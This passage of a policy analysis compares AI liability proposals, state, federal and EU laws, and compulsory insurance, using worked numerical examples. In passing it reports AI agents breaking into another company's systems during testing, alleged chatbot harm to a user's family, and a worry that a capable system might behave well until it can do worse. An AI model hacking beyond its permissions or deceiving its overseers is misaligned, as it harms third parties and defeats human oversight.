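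The method fails if near misses are rare. Weil calculates that with 1,000 near misses per disaster, courts could charge for harm up to 1,000 times what the company could pay, but with 10 they could charge for only 10 times as much. With 10 near misses per disaster and a possible loss of $10 trillion, each award would have to be $990 billion. If the company could pay only $100 billion, its ratio of payments to harm would be about 0.11. In that case Weil would consider requiring government approval before release.

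American courts would also have to relax their limits on punitive damages. The Supreme Court has suggested keeping punitive damages below ten times compensation. Under that limit, the punitive award for a $2 million injury would be less than $20 million, and the ratio would reach only about 0.12. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court also barred juries from punishing a company for harm to people outside the lawsuit.

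The possible errors are larger than under any other proposal, because nobody has measured how many near misses precede a disaster. A court that assumed 100 when the true number was 1,000 would award $9 billion each time, for a ratio of about 9. The company could also lower the awards without reducing the danger. A filter that stopped half of the small deceptions but left the risk of disaster unchanged would save the company about $450 million a year. Weil worries that a more capable system might behave well until it had a chance to do something worse.

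A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would impose strict liability for catastrophic harm without punitive damages. Victims would not have to prove a defect, and every developer of an advanced model in the chain would be liable for the whole loss. This would help victims collect but could weaken deterrence. For example, the $100 billion company would buy the $80 million safeguard under negligence but not under strict liability, so the change would double the chance of disaster.

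### Negligence with easier proof

Weil argues that strict liability slows AI only when the expected damages approach the benefits, which is when society should want caution. This holds only if customers pay the developer for all the benefits. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly because customers don't. A model that helps programmers find security flaws protects everyone who uses the repaired software, but almost none of them pay its developer. A jury in a negligence case can consider that protection. Under strict liability, the developer would pay for the harm attackers did with the model and get nothing for the attacks the model prevented.

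Negligence also covers more situations than product liability, which mostly depends on a commercial sale or distribution. Ramakrishnan lists risky use inside the company, theft of a model's weights and free publication of the weights, all of which product liability covers badly. This gap matters because, in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An AI company whose agents do this during its own testing has not sold anyone a product.

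Ramakrishnan would change negligence law in two ways. The first is the duty described in the fourth section, which would let victims recover damages when a system does something that would be fraud or another serious wrong if a person did it. The second is a malfunction rule, under which a plaintiff who showed that a model had clearly malfunctioned could take her case to a jury without expert evidence that the developer was careless. A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it had been careful.

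Suppose these changes raised the share of the harm that a careless developer in the running example expected to pay for from 10% to 40%. Because careful developers owe nothing, the developer would choose to meet a 99.9% standard once that share passed 25%. Society's cost would fall from $34.8 million to $20 million. The changes would work best for obvious errors such as a double charge. They would do little about a refund that is $30 short, because customers don't notice it.

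The errors are moderate. If juries treated every malfunction as proof of carelessness, developers would in effect be strictly liable, and the ratio would be at most 1 unless awards exceeded the harm.

### Contracts in place of lawsuits

Dean Ball would rely mainly on contracts. In his Hyperdimensional essay, he proposes that AI systems representing the developer and the customer negotiate terms for each commercial use based on its estimated risk. A florist might get a generous promise to cover its losses, and a hospital a much smaller one. Lawmakers could set minimum terms, and developers would have to publish basic information about training and testing. In exchange, developers would get a shield against tort claims.

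This could work for losses between businesses. A promise to cover the $250 that each failure costs a business leads the developer to choose 99.8% reliability (see the seventh section), which is better than the 99.68% that existing law may produce. But the businesses' customers bear the other $750, and a cyclist hit by a self-driving car bears her whole injury. Ball says the contracts could include compensation for third parties, but neither side has much reason to pay for it unless the law requires it.

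Readers made the same objection in the comments on Hyperdimensional. One pointed out that when a careless developer injures someone who has no contract with it, the law must still decide which of them bears the loss, and the developer could have prevented it more easily. The terms people accept in a contract also depend on what they could sue for without one, so removing tort claims would weaken customers' bargaining position. Another reader described a user who misuses an AI system, hurts a stranger and can't pay.

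Ball replied that safety advocates pay too much attention to third parties, that harm to real bystanders is probably rare, and that contracts can cover some of it. He accepts that contracts don't cover catastrophes, and he thinks random judges and juries should not decide highly technical questions. He may be right that complete strangers are a small share of the victims today. But a business's customers have no contract with the developer either, and in the running example they bear three quarters of the harm.

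### State bills that treat AI as a product

New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607 would make chatbot providers liable for injuries to users even if they took all reasonable care. Giella (2026), in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*, reports that the bill would cover general-purpose and customer service chatbots and would apply to businesses that offer them as well as companies that build them. Lawmakers introduced it on October 5, 2026. One committee approved it two weeks later, and the Assembly Appropriations Committee was still considering it in mid-November.

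Under the bill, users would not have to argue that a chatbot is a product or find out how the company trained it. However, it creates a duty only to users. If a chatbot feeds a man's delusions and he kills his mother, as the Soelberg suits allege, her estate would have to rely on other law. Shavell's analysis suggests that victims like her, who are not users, need strict liability most.

The bill would also let users recover lawyers' fees when a provider violates its requirements. If that applied to the running example's $1,000 errors, and each case cost $20,000 in fees, the developer would pay $21,000 for every case it lost. The payment ratio would be 2.1 if 10% of victims sued and won, but only 0.21 if 1% did. Fee awards make small claims worth bringing, but they also make the ratio depend heavily on how many people sue.

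Another part of the bill would generally bar providers from keeping chat logs for more than two years. This would protect privacy, but the logs are often the best evidence of what a chatbot told someone.

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, the model bill whose limits on contracts the seventh section described, takes the opposite approach to records. Developers would have to keep test results and logs for at least six years, and a court could hold missing records against them. The bill would classify the most capable general-purpose models as products, even when a company provides them as an online service. Any company in the supply chain whose conduct helped cause the harm could have to pay for all of it. Following regulations or industry practice would not be enough to defeat a claim.

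A developer would also remain responsible for foreseeable changes to a model it had published, so it would gain less by publishing the weights. The bill would have less effect on the refund agent, whose failures mostly cause financial losses.

Joint liability could make deployers pay far more than their share of the damages, since a business with 5% of the responsibility might have to pay for everything if the developer went bankrupt. That risk gives the business a strong reason to check the model's work, but it might also decide not to use the model at all.

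### Bills in Congress

The AI LEAD Act, introduced in the Senate in 2025, would create a federal right to sue over harm from AI systems, but it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before its current term ends in January 2027. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) explains that developers could face claims for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express promise and strict liability. According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, plaintiffs would not always need to show a reasonable alternative design, since they could argue that a design was manifestly unreasonable. This would help plaintiffs who can't say how a developer should have trained its model differently.

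Deployers could ask a court to drop them from a case if the developer is available and able to pay, but would stay liable for misuse and unauthorized changes. As the sixth section showed, businesses that never pay for failures stop checking the agent's work, which raises society's cost by $2.9 million. This increase depends on whether courts count skipping a worthwhile check as misuse.

According to a summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee, the act would apply to any suit that began after its passage, even over earlier harm. That would compensate more victims, but it can't change how careful developers were before the act passed. It would also expose companies to claims they had not included in their prices, much as aircraft makers were exposed to claims over old planes.

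Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of her CLAIM Act on October 7, 2026. It would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). These are the people New Jersey's bill leaves out and Ball's contracts protect least. The draft could raise their payment ratio to 0.3 or to 3, depending on the standard of care and the damages that courts award.

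Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have introduced a bill on hacking by AI agents. It would impose civil and criminal liability on both developers and operators, Graham reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (2026). According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), Hawley said developers would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment.

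This split gives both sides a reason to be careful, but recklessness is harder to prove than negligence. A developer that carelessly failed to foresee a break-in would owe nothing under this test, though a victim might still have an ordinary negligence claim. Law professor Paul Ohm told Hawley's subcommittee that existing criminal laws, which legislators wrote with human offenders in mind, may also fail because they often require proof of intent. He urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers.

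### Safe harbors

A safe harbor protects a firm from some liability if the firm meets stated conditions. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes versions that offer immunity in exchange for outside audits and disclosure. Safe harbors are attractive mainly because a developer that is immune from lawsuits has less reason to hide bad test results.

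Suppose the developer in the running example can escape liability by reaching 99.9% reliability, which costs $10 million a year. If its payment ratio is 0.5, prevention and damages would otherwise cost it $14.1 million, so it chooses the safe harbor. If its ratio is 0.1, they would cost it only $6.3 million, so it stays at 99.68% reliability. A voluntary safe harbor therefore works only if developers would otherwise expect to pay substantial damages.

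A standard set too low does more damage. If the condition were 99.5% reliability, a developer with a ratio of 0.25 could cut its costs from $10 million to $2 million by accepting it. If buyers noticed no more than 4% of the harm, the developer would reduce reliability from 99.8% to 99.5%, and society's cost would rise from $25 million to $52 million.

In his Hyperdimensional essay, Ball offers two safe harbors as compromises. One would protect companies that accept regulation by a central public or private body. The other would protect companies that follow best practices, which the industry might write. A reader replied that the second would weaken existing law, which lets juries consider industry standards and still find them inadequate. Companies competing with one another would probably write easy standards, and on the example's numbers the objection is serious.

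Senator Cynthia Lummis's Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025 would protect developers from liability when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems, if the developers disclose how the systems work. This resembles the rule in the sixth section that makes the lawyer liable. In that section's model, the rule makes society $208 per case better off when the AI is 40% accurate, because the lawyer checks its advice, but $241 per case worse off when the AI is 90% accurate. The disclosure requirement could matter more than the liability protection, because the conflicts in the model largely disappear once lawyers know how accurate the AI is.

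### Overriding state law

Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar are drafting a bill that would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophes. They had published no text by mid-September. The bill would also let the government block the release of some models and would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) adds that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that companies are taking reasonable steps. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) called the bill the most likely route to action in 2026 but expected the negotiations to be difficult.

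The effect on the payment ratio depends on who can enforce the duty and what the override covers. If only the government could enforce the duty, victims would gain no new claim. If the override covered tort suits as well as state AI statutes, victims would lose the claims they have. Suppose lawsuits make the running example's developer pay for 25% of the harm and its buyers notice another 4%. Removing the lawsuits would reduce reliability from 99.81% to 99.5% and raise society's cost from about $24 million to $52 million a year. A duty limited to catastrophes would not replace the lost incentive to prevent ordinary errors.

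Other drafts divide federal and state authority differently. Ball has drafted a federal statute that would replace state rules on how developers design, train, test and release models, but would keep general state law, including tort law. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft of March 2026 would impose a duty of care on developers and deployers and override some state AI rules. It would still let states give people more protection, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). In the House, a draft by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte would suspend state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

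A single national rule has an advantage, since a company that sells everywhere may otherwise have to follow the strictest state's rule. But if the national rule is mistaken, developers everywhere will follow it, and no state will be able to test whether a different rule works better.

### Two narrow state laws

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from using the defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. Other defenses remain, including lack of causation and the fault of other people. The law probably has little effect on the payment ratio, because jurors who can't blame the AI may blame the victim or the user more, as often happened in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues.

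Colorado's 2026 law, which takes effect in 2027, requires courts to divide fault between developers and deployers in some discrimination cases. This gives both a reason to prevent discrimination, but each pays only for its own share. A precaution that costs the deployer 60 cents and prevents $1 of harm is worthwhile for society, but a deployer that bears half the harm will not take it.

### The European Union

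The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software and AI systems and goes further than any American law. Ball wrote in his Hyperdimensional essay that European rules of this kind don't apply to AI systems, but this directive does.

Victims still have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but the directive makes this much easier. If a victim presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume a defect if the company withholds that evidence, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that a defect or causal link is likely. The company can rebut all of these presumptions.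 The rule on obvious malfunctions resembles Ramakrishnan's proposal for negligence law.

The directive also prevents companies from reducing what they owe by blaming someone else. If a defect and a careless driver together injure a bystander, the manufacturer owes her the full loss and can then try to recover part of it from the driver. In *Benavides*, Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.6 million out of $129 million. Under the European rule, with the same finding and valuation, it would have owed the victims all $129 million, a payment ratio of 1 before any recovery from the driver. It probably would not have owed punitive damages.

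Under a state-of-the-art defense, a manufacturer avoids this liability if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. The test is what anyone could have discovered, so a company does not benefit from failing to look for defects. But a developer could argue that nobody knew how to detect a particular flaw in a trained model. The defense is weaker for a company that keeps control of its product through updates, because the test then includes knowledge gained after release. Member states may remove the defense.

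The directive excludes purely financial losses, so it would hardly affect the refund agent in the running example. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, might have filled some of that gap by helping victims bring fault-based claims under national law. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and presume that a company's breach of duty had caused the AI's harmful output.

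The European Parliament split on October 22, 2026, over reviving the withdrawn AI liability proposal (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal a big mistake. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, wants a law that also covers testing and development, which would cover break-ins by agents that a company has not yet sold. Arba Kokalari of the center-right replied that the AI Act, the EU's main AI safety law, already provides a full set of rules. The AI Act lets regulators fine companies but gives victims no right to damages, so it can't replace a liability law as a source of compensation.

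### Comparing the proposals

| Proposal | What it would correct | What it would leave or add |
|---|---|---|
| Weil's strict liability with punitive damages | Harm larger than the company's assets | Awards based on guesses about rare disasters |
| Ramakrishnan's negligence rules | Difficulty of proving carelessness; some financial losses | Small errors that nobody notices |
| Ball's contracts | Businesses' financial losses | Harm to people outside the contract |
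| New Jersey A5607 | Users' difficulty in proving carelessness | Harm to strangers; unpredictable legal fees |
| Future of Life Institute's product bill | Missing evidence; contracts that shift liability | Most purely financial losses |
| AI LEAD Act | Difficulty of proposing a better-trained model | Less reason for deployers to check |
| CLAIM Act draft | Strangers' difficulty in suing | Depends on its standard of care |
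| Hawley–Murphy bill | Unpaid harm from hacking by agents | Design that is careless but not reckless |
| Senate duty-of-care draft | Catastrophic risks before release | Lost claims, if it overrides state tort law |
| Safe harbors | Excessive liability; secrecy about tests | Low reliability, if the standard is low |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Difficulty of proof; blame shifted to others | Purely financial losses |

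### A fair-sounding rule that discourages testing

Suppose a legislature wants people to recover their financial losses from AI errors, but makes developers pay only for harm from faults they knew about, because it thinks charging them for other faults would be unfair.

In the running example, the agent has a hidden fault that causes 2,000 failures a year. These failures do $2 million of harm and cost the developer $500,000 in lost business. An audit costing $100,000 would find the fault. Fixing it would cost either $200,000 or $3 million, with equal probability.

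Before the law passes, the audit is worthwhile. The developer gains $300,000 by fixing the fault if the fix is cheap, and leaves the fault alone if the fix is expensive. Its average gain is $150,000, which is more than the audit costs. After the law passes, if the developer finds a fault that is expensive to fix, it owes $2 million in damages. An audit would now lose the developer $950,000 on average, so it doesn't run one. The expected harm from the fault rises from $1 million a year to $2 million, and the victims still recover nothing.

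Ramakrishnan fears a broader version of this effect, in which the threat of lawsuits discourages the leading developers from investigating and disclosing risks that only they can find. Strict liability avoids this problem in the example, because the developer would owe the $2 million whether or not it knew of the fault, and would gain about $1 million on average from the audit. Ordinary negligence also reduces the problem by covering faults that a developer should have known about. Hawley's test of reckless design is more likely to discourage investigation, since recklessness usually means ignoring a known risk. The Future of Life Institute's rule on missing records would help, because a developer could lose its case for having no test results to show.

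## Adding insurance or safety regulation to liability

Courts can't collect money that a developer doesn't have, and they never hear about most failures that victims don't notice. Governments can respond by setting safety rules in advance. They can also require developers to carry insurance, which gives insurers a reason to check how careful developers are.

### Four criteria for choosing

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares lawsuits with safety rules on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for all the harm, whether the injurer would face a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

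Liability leaves decisions about care to the firm, which usually knows its own risks best. A regulator has to write one rule for many firms, but the rule applies even to a firm that would go bankrupt before paying full damages or that nobody would sue.

Suppose two agents each do 10 million tasks a year, with the running example's cost curve. One changes hotel bookings, and its failures cost $250 each. The other pays suppliers, and its failures cost $4,000 each. The best reliability levels are 99.8% and 99.95%, at a combined cost to society of $50 million a year. A regulator who knew only the average harm would require 99.93% of both, which would raise the cost to $58.3 million. Under strict liability, each developer would choose its own level, but both levels would be too low if the developers expected to pay for only part of the harm. Liability costs society less than the rule if the payment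 ratio, the share of the harm that developers expect to pay for, is above about 0.32. At a ratio of 0.1, liability costs society $87 million a year.

### An ordinary error and a catastrophic misuse

| Criterion | A refund agent's $1,000 error | A criminal uses a model to attack power grids |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows more about the risk | The developer, from its own records | The developer knows the model, but the government may know more about attackers |
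| Could the developer pay? | Usually, unless it is a small start-up | No, if the loss is $1 trillion |
| Would victims sue and win? | Rarely | Doubtful, since they must trace the attack to one model |
| Running costs | High for courts, because claims are small and numerous | Low for regulators, because few companies build such models |

For the refund agent, the developer's better knowledge is a reason to use liability, but the lack of lawsuits is a reason to add rules. A regulator could require developers to look for errors and tell the affected customers, which would address the lack of lawsuits without the regulator having to choose a reliability level. If this raised the payment ratio from 0.1 to 0.4 under strict liability, society's cost would fall from $34.8 million to $22.1 million a year.

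Shavell expects liability to cost less to run than regulation because courts act only after someone is hurt, whereas regulators must check everyone. This advantage disappears when small errors are frequent. Polinsky and Shavell estimate that each dollar of compensation comes with a dollar in legal costs, so if all 10,000 victims sued over their $10 million in harm, the legal costs would be another $10 million.

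For the attack on power grids, the developer's limited assets and the difficulty of suing both favor safety regulation. The threat of a lawsuit won't deter the attacker either. *Insuring emerging risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) points out that terrorists rarely have assets that a court could seize.

The $100 billion company from the fourth section rejects an $80 million safeguard that would prevent $500 million of expected harm a year. A regulator could require the safeguard, and doing so would be worthwhile even if the true risk were only a sixth of the regulator's estimate. A bigger danger than overestimating the risk is that the regulator requires a safeguard that doesn't work, since it knows less than the developer about how the model behaves.

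### Rules as a minimum

Many risky activities are subject to both rules and lawsuits. Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) explains why with an example in which each firm could cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. Each firm knows its own figure, but the regulator knows only how the figures are distributed across firms. If the regulator relied on a rule alone, it would require every firm to spend about $86 on care.

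If each firm has $80,000 in assets and victims sue 90% of the time, liability alone does better than that rule. Combining the two does better still, and the best rule then requires firms to spend only $70. That minimum affects only firms that would cause less than about $13,000 of harm, because the threat of lawsuits leads the others to spend more. If firms have $60,000 in assets and victims sue half the time, liability is so weak that the best rule requires $86 again and lawsuits add nothing.

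The rule should also be stricter when the regulator knows about a danger that firms underestimate. In a variation of the example, the best minimum rises from $70 to $81 if the regulator learns that accidents do $10,000 more harm than firms expect. A regulator that collected incident reports from many businesses might discover that a widely used model was riskier than any one business realized.

### What $50 billion of compulsory cover would do

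An insurer that would have to pay for a disaster charges for the risk every year. Without insurance, the $100 billion company has an expected payment of $100 million a year for a 1-in-1,000 annual chance of a $1 trillion loss, because it can pay at most $100 billion. If the law made it buy $50 billion of cover, an insurer that charged only its expected payouts would charge $50 million a year.

| | No cover | $50 billion, premium follows the risk | $50 billion, fixed premium |
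|---|---|---|---|
| Money available to victims | $100 billion | $150 billion | $150 billion |
| Company's expected yearly cost | $100 million | $150 million | $150 million |
| Payment ratio | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Company's yearly saving if it halves the risk | $50 million | $75 million | $50 million |

If the premium follows the risk, the company would adopt a $60 million safeguard that it would otherwise reject. It still wouldn't adopt the $80 million one. The insurer wouldn't insist on that one either, because the safeguard would reduce expected payouts by only $25 million a year. The cover would have to reach $60 billion to make the $80 million safeguard worthwhile.

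If the premium is fixed, the payment ratio still rises to 0.15, but the company has no more reason to be careful. The insurance compensates more victims and makes the system more expensive to run. Shavell shows that the company may even become less careful, because paying the premium leaves it with less to lose. In this example the effect is tiny, since the company has $99.95 billion at stake instead of $100 billion.

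Shavell found that most laws that require insurance let a firm count its own assets toward the required amount. Under such a law, a company with $100 billion in assets would already meet a $50 billion requirement and wouldn't have to buy insurance.

Cover on this scale may also be unavailable. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, estimates that no company's policies against accidents and liability total more than $20 billion. That much cover would raise the payment ratio only to 0.12. A government could raise the ratio to 1 by insuring the remaining $900 billion for a premium of $900 million a year. Trout notes that such a premium would in effect be a tax on risk. It would work only if the government could estimate the risk and see when a developer had reduced it.

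### Ordinary failures and moral hazard

Compulsory insurance works better for ordinary failures, because an insurer can count them. The start-up in the fourth section had $3 million and would owe $10 million a year in damages at 99.9% reliability. If an insurer covered all its damages and based the premium on its failure rate, the start-up would pay for the full expected harm through its premium, so it would choose 99.9% reliability.

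The government could instead require the start-up to hold $10 million in assets, but that might keep a worthwhile agent off the market. Shavell finds that insurance is the better requirement if insurers can see how careful firms are. If they can't, an asset requirement may be better, because it doesn't make the firms that meet it less careful.

Insurance can also create what economists call moral hazard, making a developer less careful when liability was already working. The running example's larger developer can pay its damages, so strict liability leads it to choose 99.9% reliability. If it bought full coverage at a fixed premium, only its buyers would give it a reason to prevent failures. If they noticed 4% of the harm, it would choose 99.5% reliability, and society's cost would rise from $20 million to $52 million a year.

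An insurer can limit moral hazard by making the developer pay part of each claim. If the developer paid a quarter of each claim, it would choose 99.81% reliability, and the cost to society would be about $24 million. The insurer can also audit the agent, charge a lower premium for a lower failure rate, or refuse to cover a developer that lacks certain safeguards.

Liability insurance doesn't help with failures that nobody sues over, since it pays only what the policyholder owes. If victims claim for only a tenth of the harm, the insurer's payouts and a fair premium will reflect only that tenth.

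### What insurers do now

As of March 2026, policies that don't mention AI accounted for over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026). Premiums for these policies don't reflect the risk from AI, so they give businesses little reason to choose more reliable agents. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but in another survey only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

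Insurers are starting to exclude AI from these policies. Since January 2026, a standard US form has let them exclude generative AI from general liability cover. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have filed their own exclusions, and state regulators have approved over 80% of such forms. An exclusion restores a developer's incentive to be careful if the developer can pay the damages itself, but otherwise it leaves victims with less compensation.

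A few insurers now sell policies for AI failures such as invented answers and leaked data, with coverage up to $50 million. That is enough to cover the $10 million a year that the developer in the running example would owe, but only a thousandth of the $50 billion in the catastrophe example. Trout and colleagues describe these policies as expensive, scarce and often narrow, but do not list prices.

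They propose that insurers price cover mainly by multiplying the cost of a failure, its probability and the amount of use. For the running example, this gives $1,000 × 0.001 × 10 million, or $10 million a year. Insurers would then add a profit margin and adjust for the type of business and the risk that many customers have losses at once. Past claims are a poor guide to the probability because agents change within months, so insurers would test an agent under realistic conditions to estimate how often it fails, and attack it to estimate how bad a failure could be. The group hopes this will make cover worth billions of dollars per company possible by 2030.

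Premium discounts would have to be large to change what developers do. Cyber insurers offer up to 25% off for good security, and nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% after engineering inspections. At 99.8% reliability, the running example's premium would be $20 million before the insurer's profit. A 25% discount for reaching 99.9% would save the developer $5 million, the same as the cost of the improvement. The fair discount would be 50%, because expected claims would halve.

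The proposal has a gap in the middle of the supply chain, where models are developed. Three companies provide the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one faulty model could cause losses for thousands of policyholders at once. Trout and colleagues therefore suggest that policies for businesses exclude losses from such faults for now. An insurer's discounts would then not reach the model's developer, which is usually best placed to prevent the faults.

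### Insurance for the largest developers

In a 2025 analysis, Trout expects insurers to reduce harm most where accidents are rare, very large and hurt people who aren't customers. He thinks the market already gives developers good reasons to be careful about small failures. That argument is less convincing for the refund agent, because businesses choose it but their customers bear most of the harm.

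Trout doesn't think insurance would do much about the largest developers' limited assets, since those assets exceed any coverage they could buy. He sees more promise in using insurance to correct other problems. Developers race one another for customers, their safety research also helps rivals who don't pay for it, and one company's disaster could damage the whole industry's reputation. A single insurer covering every developer would pay for a disaster at any of them, so it would have a reason to fund safety research they could all use.

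Trout therefore proposes compulsory insurance that covers only catastrophes, from one specialist insurer that the developers would ideally own together. He would not let a company meet the requirement through an insurer it owns alone, because the company would then be checking itself. Trout, who is also the 2026 blueprint's lead author, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which maintains a certification standard for AI agents.

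Insurers are less help with deliberate attacks. Trout says no insurer will replace the police, and the blueprint acknowledges that insurers will struggle to price or control criminal misuse. Insurance is therefore a weaker substitute for safety rules against the attack on power grids than against an accident inside a developer's own systems.

Weil and colleagues (2024) propose combining strict liability for some AI harms, compulsory insurance for some uses, and punitive damages for risks too large to insure. They might ease the law for self-driving cars that are demonstrably safer. Carmakers can often cover their own losses, so they may buy less insurance than drivers do. If so, insurers will have less influence over car safety as software takes over the driving.

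### Whether meeting a safety rule should end liability

American courts usually treat breaking a safety law as negligence in itself, but a company that obeys the law can still lose a lawsuit. This gives companies a reason to go beyond what the law requires when doing so is cheap.

Suppose a regulator requires the $80 million safeguard, which reduces the $100 billion company's expected harm to $500 million a year. The company then finds a $2 million change that would cut the remaining risk by a tenth, preventing $50 million of expected harm. If the company is still strictly liable, the change saves it $5 million in expected payments, so it makes the change. Even a payment ratio of 0.1 can therefore motivate very cheap improvements. If obeying the rule ends its liability, the change saves it nothing, so it doesn't make the change. It would also have no liability to insure, so no insurer would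 be checking its work.

Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that obeying a safety standard should sometimes reduce or end liability, because when courts make errors, the fear of lawsuits can discourage useful activity. Ausness, in *The Case for a "Strong" Regulatory Compliance Defense*, lists specific and uniform requirements among the advantages of rules set in advance.

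In the fifth section's example, courts award four times the harm, so a strictly liable developer chooses 99.95% reliability, at a cost to society of $25 million. If a regulator correctly required 99.9% and complying ended liability, the developer would stay at 99.9% and the cost would fall to $20 million. Setting the rule too low would do more damage, as the low safe harbor did in the previous section. Regulators would also have to update the rule as AI improved, because developers would have little reason to exceed it.

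As a compromise, a company that obeys the rule could avoid punitive damages but still owe compensation. In the last example, the payment ratio would fall from 4 to 1, so the developer would choose 99.9% and still have a reason to make low-cost improvements. But if only a quarter of victims recovered damages, the punitive damages would have been making up for the compensation the others never received. Removing them would lower the ratio from 1 to 0.25, and only the rule would keep a strictly liable developer from dropping to 99.8%.
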